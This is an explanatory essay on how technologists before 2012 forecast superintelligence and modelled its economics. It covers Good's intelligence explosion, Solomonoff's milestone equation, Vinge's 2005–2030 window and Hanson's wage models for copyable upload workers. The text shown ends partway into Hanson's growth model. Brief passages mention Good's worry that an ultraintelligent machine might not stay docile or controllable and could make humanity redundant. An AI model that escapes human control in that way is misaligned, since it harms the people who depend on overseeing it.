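# Forecasts and economic arguments about superintelligence among technologists before 2012

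## The people, the meeting places and the basic ideas

Superintelligence means an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds across nearly all kinds of thinking. Between the 1960s and 2011, when no machine was close to it, a loose group of mathematicians, science-fiction writers, programmers, economists and investors argued about when it would arrive and how it would affect growth, wages and wealth. Some predicted dates, while others built economic models of a world where workers could be copied like software. Most of this work took place on email lists, in small magazines, at conferences and on blogs, and enough of it survives in public archives that readers can now compare the forecasts with what happened.

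### Where they met

The oldest of the meeting places, the Foresight Institute, grew out of nanotechnology. K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in Palo Alto in 1986, the same year Drexler argued in his book *Engines of Creation* that tiny machines would one day manufacture almost anything atom by atom. Its first conference, in October 1989, drew about 150 people, according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999).

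The Extropians came next, and they matter most for the 1990s. Two graduate students, Max More and Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, naming it after an invented opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. They had no money, More later recalled in a comment at Roots of Progress. According to the sociologist James Hughes in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), an email list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and a series of conferences from 1994. Hughes describes a movement that combined enthusiasm for life extension, space travel and thinking machines with strongly libertarian politics.

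Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence and a regular on the Extropians list, started the SL4 list for more extreme topics. The name is short for "Shock Level Four". According to a participant's account, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, it refers to Yudkowsky's view that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000 and the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July of that year. Yudkowsky became a research fellow at the Institute, which later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

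In 2006 the Institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, it regularly attracted more than 800 people. Overcoming Bias, a group blog with ties to Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, started that November. It covered errors in human judgement and had a few dozen authors, but according to its *About* page, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky left for a sister site, Less Wrong, early in 2009.

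### How small the circle was

In March 1995 a reporter for the British newspaper *The Observer* spent a Sunday with the Extropians of Los Angeles. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people reading the email list. The Extropy Institute was a room upstairs in More's apartment. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *The Extropian Creed*. A programmer who recently put the old email archive online reports in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* that it holds some 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day.

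These were mostly young men who worked with computers. Hughes cites a poll of the list from early 2002 in which more than 80% were male, more than half were under thirty, and 56% called themselves libertarian or some variety of anarchist. Hughes, a critic from the left, thought these politics made it hard for the group to answer worries about fairness and safety. Neighbouring subcultures overlapped heavily. On the eve of the first Extropian conference, Whitaker (1994), in *PARTY*, invited "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers" to his house in Cupertino. The cypherpunks were programmers who promoted encryption to protect privacy.

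The same people keep turning up. In 1998 Hanson organised a debate on the singularity as the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had described it in a 1993 essay. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people Hanson invited, including himself, thirteen of whom sent comments. Only three of the 34 were economists: Hanson, Brad De Long and Hal Varian. In 2006 a small blog announced the launch of Overcoming Bias under the headline *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases*, and all five founders it named had been on Hanson's list. So had ten of the people who spoke at the Summits up to 2011, going by the programmes on MIRI's page. These writers had been reading one another's email for years, so when several of them agree on a date or a mechanism, they aren't independent witnesses.

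Money was scarce at first. Yudkowsky (1999) set up a short-lived forerunner of SL4, and in *LIST: Singularitarians* he described his fellow enthusiasts as "rather oversupplied with brains relative to money" and promised to relax the entry standards for any millionaire who was even mildly interested. Seven years later Thiel, who by then ran a hedge fund, moderated the first Summit, and his fund co-sponsored it.

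### Why universities stayed out of it

The people who debated the largest economic change anyone had imagined met in an apartment in Marina del Rey, not in an economics department. Hanson's *The Economics of Science Fiction* explains why academics avoided the subject. It is very hard to say anything rigorous about the distant future, and sloppy, wishful thinkers dominate the subject, so academics stay away to avoid being taken for one of them. This is a sensible career decision for each academic, but it leaves the subject to the sloppy thinkers. If Hanson is right, the lack of academic work is only weak evidence about whether the subject has merit.

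Hanson also saw a gap between the people who thought carefully about future technology and professional economists. The first group, in and around "hard" science fiction, knew physics and computing but very little social science, and Hanson found their economic assumptions "laughable". When economists looked more than a few years ahead, they stopped discussing particular technologies and assumed that the economy as a whole would go on working much as it does today. Hanson wanted to take a technology from science fiction seriously and work out what would follow from ordinary supply and demand.

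Drexler's experience partly fits this account. By November 1998 his conference had a Nobel laureate as its main speaker and more than 120 registered participants from universities and government laboratories. Yet MIT Technology Review found that many of the scientists were keen to keep their distance from Drexler and from his institute's links with cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. That looks like Hanson's mechanism. But some scientists stayed away because they had looked at the ideas and did not believe them. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides told the magazine that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, declined as real expertise in building small things grew.

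Hanson published his first paper on the economics of copied minds in *Extropy* and an early one on explosive growth in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, where the economists best placed to find the mistakes were unlikely to see them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in these discussions, wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best of them were in some respects well ahead of anything in printed books or journals.

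### Three meanings of "singularity"

Nearly everyone in these circles used the word "singularity", but not always in the same sense. Yudkowsky sorted the uses into three schools in a 2007 post for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and separated each school's modest core claim from a much stronger one.

*Unpredictability* is Vinge's sense of the term, and the original one, since he coined it. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because you would need to be as clever as the minds making it. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it will move, you must play as well as it does. The analogy supports the strong claim less than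 it seems to, because a spectator who has no idea what Deep Blue's next move will be can still predict, with great confidence, that it will beat an amateur.

*Self-improvement.* The statistician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its supporters. Intelligence produces technology. If technology can in turn produce greater intelligence, there is a feedback loop, an "intelligence explosion" in which each generation of machines speeds up the design of the next. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to only half of another, the total from a single first step is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which adds up to 2. If the average is nine-tenths, the total is 10, which is large but finite. If the average is above 1, the sum has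 no limit, and the process runs until it hits some physical obstacle.

Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the idea of accelerating trends. Its advocates argue that technology helps to build more technology, so change speeds up, and people who judge the future by the pace of their own past will underestimate it. In the strong version of the idea, progress follows curves smooth enough for a forecaster to predict when a given invention, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

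Yudkowsky mainly argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's curve of computer performance to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, predicts events that are unpredictable according to Vinge's strong claim. It also assumes that progress will stay on its old curve after much faster minds have taken over the research, which contradicts the strong claim about self-improvement.

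Hanson accepted one sense of "singularity" and rejected another. He thought that the world economy had sped up in the past and might well speed up again, very sharply, and he wrote papers on what would then happen to wages and population. Those papers would make no sense if the strong form of Vinge's claim were true, because there would be nothing to calculate. Hanson is roughly in the position of the spectator at the chess match, unable to predict the individual moves but perhaps able to use supply and demand to predict something about the result.

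The schools mixed anyway, sometimes within the Singularity Institute itself. Its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), defined the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. This describes an event and implies nothing about how fast change would follow. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release for the first Summit to the SL4 list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The release added accelerating technology to the Institute's definition and then quoted Kurzweil, who used the word for a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. It therefore helps to check which meaning a writer intends each time the word appears.

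### The economics

Only a few concepts are necessary to follow the models, and none of them is difficult.

The **doubling time** of a growing quantity is how long it takes to become twice as large. If something grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. At 4.7% growth a year, that is 0.693 / 0.0459, or 15.1 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer when growth is slow. Hanson put the doubling time of the modern world economy at about 15 years and measured everything else against that pace. Doubling times are easier to grasp than percentages when growth is extreme. An economy that doubled every month would grow by 409,500% in a year, to 4,096 times its original size.

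**Marginal product** is the extra output from one more unit of something, such as one more worker. If ten carpenters make 100 chairs a week and eleven make 106, the eleventh carpenter's marginal product is six chairs, even though the average is still more than nine. The owner will not pay that carpenter more than six chairs are worth, after materials, and if the owner offers much less, a competitor can offer more. Competition therefore keeps pay near the marginal product, for all eleven carpenters if they are interchangeable. As a result, output per worker can be high while wages fall. If a machine becomes able to do the eleventh carpenter's work for the price of two chairs, nobody has a reason to pay a human more than that for the same job.

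A machine raises a worker's marginal product if it is a **complement** and lowers it if it is a **substitute**. The standard example is the horse. Better carriages complemented horses because they let the same animal pull more people further. Cars replaced the horse's pulling, and once they were cheap enough, a working horse on most roads earned less than the cost of its feed and stable, so owners stopped breeding replacements. Computers can be both complements and substitutes for workers, helping people in the jobs they still hold while taking over other jobs. The argument over wages is largely about which effect is stronger and when.

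The comparison with horses has an important flaw, because people, unlike horses, can own machines. A fall in wages therefore does not determine what happens to wealth. If labour were worth almost nothing, someone with savings could still grow rich, while someone who lives only by working could starve.

The **real rate of return** is the yield on an investment after inflation. If a fund pays 7% in a year when prices rise by 3%, the owner's money buys 1.07 / 1.03 = 1.039 times as much as before, so the real return is about 3.9%. A saver who reinvested all of it would double the fund's purchasing power in a little over 18 years. Real returns limit how quickly wealth can grow through investment, so a technology that made the whole economy double every few months would need investments with far higher returns than today's. Real returns also partly reflect what people expect. Someone who is sure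 of being far richer in twenty years has little reason to save now, and will lend only at a high rate. If most investors expected sudden abundance, interest rates should therefore be high.

### Two separate questions

All of these debates involve two questions: when machines will match and then exceed human intelligence, and how fast the economy will change once they do. Writers often treated an answer to one as settling the other. Kurzweil addressed the first in the 2006 press release, where he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell a machine's typed conversation from a person's. He took the title of his talk at the Summit a month later from the second question, whether the "takeoff" would be hard (very fast) or soft (gradual). Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman machines.

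When human-level machines will arrive and how quickly the economy will grow afterwards are separate questions. A person could expect the machines by 2030 and think growth will then rise slowly over decades as businesses reorganise around them, while another could expect them only in 2150 but think output will then double every few weeks. Falling chip prices and estimates of the brain's computing power are mostly evidence about the date. Estimating the speed requires knowing how past economies accelerated, how much harder each further improvement becomes, and whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

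The arrival date and the speed of takeoff are not wholly independent, though. If computers become cheap long before anyone works out the software, the first program that can do human work could run in millions of copies almost at once, so a later arrival would mean a faster takeoff.

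## The first dated forecasts, 1965 to 1993

Most of the ideas that circulated on the Extropians list were older than the list. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, included I. J. Good, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge among those who had discussed an intelligence explosion earlier. Good set out the argument in the 1960s, Solomonoff expressed a version of it as an equation in 1985, and Vinge gave a range of dates in 1993. None of them had much evidence for when an intelligence explosion would happen.

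### Good and the last invention

Good raised the idea in a 1951 book review and a 1959 IBM research report, then wrote a chapter on it, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), for a book of scientific speculation that he helped to edit. He reasoned that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only about a million of those years involved human forms. A machine with the potential of a baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and much cheaper one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

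The better-known version of the argument is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in late 1962 and early 1963. It starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

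If the machine beats every human at every intellectual task, it beats every human at designing machines. But it doesn't follow that it can design something better than itself, because its own design might already be close to the best that anyone could manage. It also doesn't follow that the improvements come quickly. In the 1962 chapter, Good had defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science, but the definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes nothing about speed.

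An editor's note at the end of the 1962 chapter raised the best objection of the period, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make appreciable progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, was a poor one because there may be nothing there to discover, but the objection doesn't depend on it. If designing better minds is one of the intractable problems, the machine could outclass its designers and still improve slowly. Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but said that if it did, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women.

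Good also worried that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can grow too large to run. That would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are, but he preferred other explanations. Smaller neurons might be too noisy to communicate reliably, and a larger head would make a person top-heavy. Neither would limit a machine, so if Good was right about the causes, engineers could go further than evolution did.

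A more practical objection came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomic. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. No human brain of that ability can be bought at any price, so the comparison with ordinary brains would no longer matter. Good gave no evidence for the factor of two, though his case depends on it more than on any other assumption. If an ultraintelligent machine cost a thousand times as much as an ordinary one, Bowden's objection would have held for a long time.

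### What the machine would be worth

Since the first ultraintelligent machine would be expensive, Good tried to work out what it was worth. He started from C. F. Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good thought it might not be extravagant to value the machine at a million times that, one "megakeynes" or £100,000 trillion, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

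Good thought it might be possible to simulate every neuron in a brain for a hundred billion dollars, at $10 for each artificial neuron, but he doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. At the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, that would have bought 28 million artificial neurons, while he estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons. Still, his valuation of a megakeynes was a billion times that budget, so the project would pay for itself on average if it had one chance in a billion of success.

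Good was not sure, however, that the machine's value was positive. He wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might instead become redundant. If the loss from the bad outcome equaled the gain from the good one, a successful project with even odds of either would be worth nothing on average, however many keynes were at stake. With slightly worse odds, its value would be negative. Anyone using Good's numbers to decide whether to fund the machine would need the probability that it stays docile, which he did not estimate.

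In Good's opinion, it was "more probable than not" that such a machine would appear within the twentieth century. This was compatible with his earlier guess of 1978, but much safer. The measurements behind the forecast were mostly anatomical, and some were shaky. He put the number of synapses on each neuron in the thousands, while a colleague at a recent meeting had suggested 300,000. He extrapolated from the trend in electronics that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. He assumed the rest, including that a very large artificial neural network, taught like a child through reward and correction, would pick up language and meaning largely by itself. He also expected impressive joint work by people and computers to attract large grants by about 1980, so his forecast depended partly on politicians' funding decisions.

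Good said less about work. In the 1962 chapter he expected the main machines to cause unemployment by designing efficient low-grade robots, and overpopulation by eliminating disease. He thought the machines would have to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for these problems. In the book's next chapter Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would willingly give up half their pay to have a job.

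### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff trained as a physicist and spent his career trying to get machines to infer general rules from data. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) divided the route to superintelligence into milestones and estimated the time between them. Milestone A was the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, where the modern field began. The last column below adds up his intervals, starting from 1985, using the range he thought "much more likely" for milestone B and counting "a few years" as three.

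| Milestone | What it is | When Solomonoff expected it | Dates that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 2 to 25 years away, though 1 to 50 was possible | 1987–2010 |
| C and D | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and one that can read and absorb almost any English text | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
| E | Problem-solving ability near a human's in several fields | A few years later | 1995–2023 |
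| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E | 2005–2033 |
| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years after 10,000 human-equivalent machines cost $100 million | About 2036 |

The date for milestone G comes from hardware prices. Solomonoff guessed that a computer with the power of a human brain would cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve about every four years. After ten halvings, in 2025, it would be just under $10,000. He thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computing, and that ten thousand machines would come close to matching them. Those machines would cost about $100 million in 2025. In 2005, the early end of his range for milestone F, they would have cost about $3 billion, so the early dates require a sponsor willing to spend billions.

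Solomonoff called milestone B the critical bottleneck, and the evidence on milestone C was discouraging. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields, but Lenat could not get it to invent good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff reported both failures. He also complained that the commercial success of expert systems, programs built from a specialist's knowledge of one field, was drawing bright graduate students away from general theory.

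### The equation that reaches infinity

Solomonoff then asked what would happen if someone kept spending a fixed amount each year on machine researchers whose price was falling, and if those researchers worked on making computers cheaper. He needed two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and machine together, with the original human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, starting at 1. R is yearly spending, measured so that R = 1 would buy machines equal to the whole original community in one year at the starting price. In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the year's money will buy. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A to ln 2 / 4, or 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the price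 every four years, as the industry was already doing.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Substituting this into the first equation leaves a single equation for the community:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

When something grows in proportion to the square of its size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2. If growth is proportional only to size, every doubling takes the same time and the size never becomes infinite.

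For a worked case, take Solomonoff's own spending of $10 million a year, starting when $100 million would buy the equivalent of the whole community. That makes R = 0.1. Solving the equation gives:

| Years from the start | Size of the research community | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 2 years |
| 8.1 | 4 | 1 year |
| 9.8 | 10 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 2 weeks |
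| 11.0 | infinite | zero |

The total cost is $110 million. Solomonoff calculated that a tenth of the spending would delay the infinity only to about 21.5 years, and that ten times the spending would bring it forward to about 4.6 years.

The infinity depends on the feedback in the second equation, where more researchers make the price fall faster. Without that feedback, spending and falling prices produce only exponential growth, which is fast but never infinite. If the price halves every four years however many researchers there are, the same budget produces a community of 4.3 after eleven years.

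If researchers get in one another's way, so that four times as many of them only double the pace, the infinity is delayed from 11 years to about 18. If people find the easy improvements first, so that each halving of the price takes twice as much research as the last, there is no infinity. The community then reaches a size of only 3.8 after 11 years and afterwards doubles about every five years. Solomonoff's result therefore depends on later halvings being no harder than the first. The editor's note about intractable problems in Good's 1962 book challenged much the same assumption 23 years earlier.

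Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He saw that his result depended on the cost of computing continuing to fall exponentially, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He expected several successors, but for technologies nobody had yet discovered he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought that growth by a factor of at least 100 within the eleven years was very likely. But a factor of 100 is less credible than a factor of 4, because in the model the step from 10 to 100 takes about a year and falls close to the point where he distrusted the equations.

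The halving time was the only number in the model based on past data. The $10 million price of a brain was a guess, and Solomonoff said in an afterthought that it might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which would delay everything by 6 to 13 years at his rate of progress. He thought another error might cancel this out, because a machine n times as large should produce much more than n times as much science. Its parts can share information far more fully than two scientists can by talking. Good had worried that very large brains might be impossible to organise, but neither he nor Solomonoff had data on the effect of size.

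John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth meeting, made the most pointed objection of the period. *The far out future of AI* (McCarthy, 1987) put human-level machines anywhere from five to five hundred years away. McCarthy wrote that researchers had not even identified some of the major conceptual problems, and that "mere money can't guarantee" solving them. He was not replying to Solomonoff, whose equation only applies once human-level machines exist. But the objection is serious for the dates, because halving the price of hardware every four years does not supply missing ideas. Solomonoff partly conceded this by allowing up to fifty years for milestone B. The hardware arithmetic gives 2025 as the year when the machines become affordable, but it doesn't estimate when anyone will know how to program them.

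Unlike Good's machines, the researchers in this model never need to become cleverer than people, because progress depends only on how many of them there are. Solomonoff pointed out that training the first very intelligent machine would be very expensive but training the next would cost very little, since one machine can copy its memory to another. He concluded that artificial intelligence would eventually cost less than human intelligence. He was more concerned with the shock of rapid change than with wages. He asked readers to imagine a century of discoveries and inventions, from relativity and the car to the laser and the fusion bomb, arriving in a single year, and hoped that the machines could explain each one and predict its effects on society.

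### Vinge's window

Vinge had published fiction since the 1960s, and in January 1983 he had a page in the magazine *Omni*, which he later listed among his sources. The essay that made his version of the idea famous began as a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. In it, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

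- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge took the fact that there were four possible routes to superintelligence as another reason for confidence. That is fair as long as the routes can fail independently, but he noted that the first three all depend on better computer hardware, so all three would stall if hardware did.

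Vinge expected the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but did not mention that his own dates made it very unlikely.

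Vinge based the window on the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress over the previous few decades, which he extrapolated for another thirty years. To get a date from the curve, he also needed to know how much computing power a brain has, and experts disagreed enormously about that. He reported that at a workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. At Solomonoff's pace of one halving every four years, closing a gap of a factor of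 a thousand takes 40 years, and closing one of ten billion takes 133.

The majority's range is nearly the same as Vinge's window, but Vinge expected self-aware machines to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, because the software would be tricky to devise and involve many false starts. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, and the software comes later still, the window should close later than 2030. One of the other routes might succeed sooner, and Vinge thought that improving people with computers was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, but he didn't separately estimate when that would happen.

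The second minority's view was the strongest technical objection of the time because it could refute the forecast without a philosophical argument. Vinge also mentioned the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, whose arguments against machine minds he called widely respected. Unlike Good and Solomonoff, he gave readers a way to test his forecast by describing what the world would look like if any of these critics were right. The hardware curves would begin to level off early in the 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress. There would be very powerful computers and excellent signal processing, but nothing would ever wake up. Most of the criticism in the discussion Hanson organised in 1998 addressed Vinge's stronger claims about how fast and how unpredictable the change would be.

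### What Vinge said about work

Vinge predicted that unemployment would be one symptom of the approaching Singularity, by which he meant the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the runaway change after it. He expected automation to replace jobs at higher and higher levels. Mathematical and design software already freed people from most low-level drudgery, he wrote, and truly productive work was becoming the domain of a "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He thought the old predictions of true technological unemployment would finally prove correct as the Singularity approached.

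Vinge cited no figures on employment or pay. He also skipped a step in his argument, because software that removes the drudgery from an engineer's day may complement the engineer's skills and make the engineer more valuable, and it may let more people do engineering. Yet much of the essay is about what he called intelligence amplification, where computers make people more capable. He claimed that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He didn't discuss how long the humans in such teams would add something that the machine couldn't supply more cheaply, which determines whether the teams keep their jobs.

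Vinge argued that nobody would stop automating, because every advance brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. The same competition affects wages, since an employer who keeps expensive people after rivals have switched to cheap machines will lose customers. But Vinge did not extend his argument to wages, and he did not explain how far pay would fall, who would own the machines or what would happen to people with savings.

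## What copyable workers would do to wages: Hanson's papers of 1994 to 2001

Hanson took up the questions about pay and savings that Vinge had left open over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year as an economics graduate student and after nine years in artificial intelligence research. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined a world where anyone could copy a trained worker as easily as a computer file. In 1998 he built a mathematical model of the idea, which implied that wages could rise for a long time and then halve every two years, while the economy grew ten times as fast as before.

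### Why a copied brain might come first

An upload is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, accurate enough to do that person's work. Hanson thought engineers might build one before they could design an intelligent program, because they could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. Programmers can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how it works, if they know its programming language. The brain's equivalent of that language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and nerve cells. Engineers would need a good model of how each kind of unit responds to its inputs, a way to take a brain apart and record every unit and connection, and a computer fast enough to run the result.

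Hanson thought that computers as powerful as a brain might well exist long before anyone knew how to program them to think. He believed that designing a mind is exceptionally hard, based on his own years in the field, and noted that many researchers disagreed. He said even less about how hard it is to model brain cells, though he expected early attempts to fail over details such as the hormones that regulate emotion. He had a hunch that brain modeling would succeed before anyone could design a mind, and in the paper he works out what would follow if that were right.

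### The lawyer and the loan

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who is already an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start with nothing. Hanson assumes she is indifferent to having more people like herself around, so she asks only whether the copy would have a life worth living. That depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its computer and body and repay the loan from its wages, so no one has to give it the money.

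In July 2000, in an argument on the Extropians list, Hanson compared a human who costs $50,000 a year with an upload who costs $500. If that $500 covers everything an upload needs, including hardware, the first upload to charge the human rate has $49,500 a year left for itself and its lender. If competition pushes the rate down to $5,000, the surplus is still $4,500, so lenders will keep paying for more copies until the wage falls to about $500.

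Wages would fall even if most uploads refused to be copied. It takes only a few willing lawyers, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep prices up. The wage then drops to nearly the lowest that any of them will accept, and copies of that one person may make up a large share of all contract lawyers. The total number of lawyers rises, but many of the old ones lose their jobs. Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, asked why anyone would agree to be copied if the copies would compete with them, and what return would make up for it. But refusing wouldn't protect a lawyer, because she would still have to compete with copies of those who agreed.

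Hanson expected the change to take time. New workers learn most of a job from the people around them, and early uploads would have poor bodies, so he thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. In a trade where no upload had any training, an investor could lend one upload the money to learn it and then sell many copies of that trained upload, much as a software company spends heavily on the first copy of a program and almost nothing on the rest. Hanson later suggested on the list that copies of the first few dozen people uploaded might fill nearly every job before millions of others could afford the procedure. When Bradbury asked whether the price of labour would fall to the cost of hardware plus electricity, Hanson agreed that it would once there was enough competition, although a company with valuable patents could keep it higher for a while.

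Copying would also change the typical worker, because uploads who value life even when it is hard, and who will work for very little, would soon outnumber everyone else. Lenders would speed this up by seeking them out as the most likely to repay. But Hanson did not conclude that uploads would become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves recklessly would run out of money. Those reluctant to copy would hold a shrinking share of wealth. In the long run the winners would be the uploads who earned the highest return on all their investments, including new copies, new skills and rest, and he expected them to give up any comfort that didn't pay for itself.

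### Who gains when wages fall

Hanson claimed that total wealth would rise even as wages collapsed. If a thousand lawyers each charge $50,000 a year and copies push the fee down to $500, the lawyers lose $49.5 million a year, and their clients save the same amount on the work they were already buying. The clients also buy extra legal work that is worth more than $500 a year to them but less than $50,000, and the value of that work above its cost is a net gain.

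Whether a person gains depends on what they own. Someone might have future wages worth $1 million today and $100,000 in shares. If uploads cut the value of those wages by 95% and shares rise fivefold, this person's wealth falls from $1.1 million to $550,000. Someone who started with the same $1.1 million split equally between future wages and shares ends up with nearly $2.8 million. Hanson therefore advised readers to diversify, to look for ways to sell part of their future wages, and to save more if they couldn't.

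Repayments on the loans would pass part of the uploads' wages to the lenders' shareholders, so ordinary people who held such shares could stop working and still get richer. This would require courts that enforce the debts and financial markets where people can sell claims on their future earnings. Hanson admitted that people might fail to diversify and then demand that politicians repair the damage.

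Hanson advised allowing uploads and copying, and at worst taxing them and giving the money to the losers. He opposed bans because some other country would go ahead anyway. He opposed delay because computers would keep getting cheaper, which would make the eventual change more sudden and give the first uploads a larger lead over the rest. He also warned against treating uploads as property or keeping them apart from society, since segregated groups tend to revolt. He acknowledged in a footnote that if each copy counts as a person, the tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

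### Wages in an economy that can build workers

On 30 September 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, told the Extropians list that he had finally done some formal analysis. The full paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, no longer needs uploads to come first. Any machine that can replace a worker will do. It starts from a standard equation for output:

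Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is everything the economy produces in a year and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. Each exponent measures how much output responds to an input. If α, the exponent on labour, is 0.25, then 1% more labour produces about 0.25% more output. The marginal product of labour, which sets the wage, is αY/L.

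Hanson then models labour as L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. A unit of U costs the same as a unit of ordinary computing, and this price, P, keeps falling. A buyer must recover both the interest on the purchase price and the machine's loss of value as newer ones get cheaper, so a computer has to earn (i + p)P a year, where i is the interest rate and p is the rate at which prices fall. If prices halve every two years, p is about 0.347, so at 5% interest a $1,000 computer must earn about $397 a year.

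As long as computers are expensive, human wages are lower than what a machine worker would have to earn to cover its cost, so nobody builds machine workers (U = 0) and the wage is αY/H. Ordinary computers raise output, and wages rise with output per person, so these computers complement human labour in this period.

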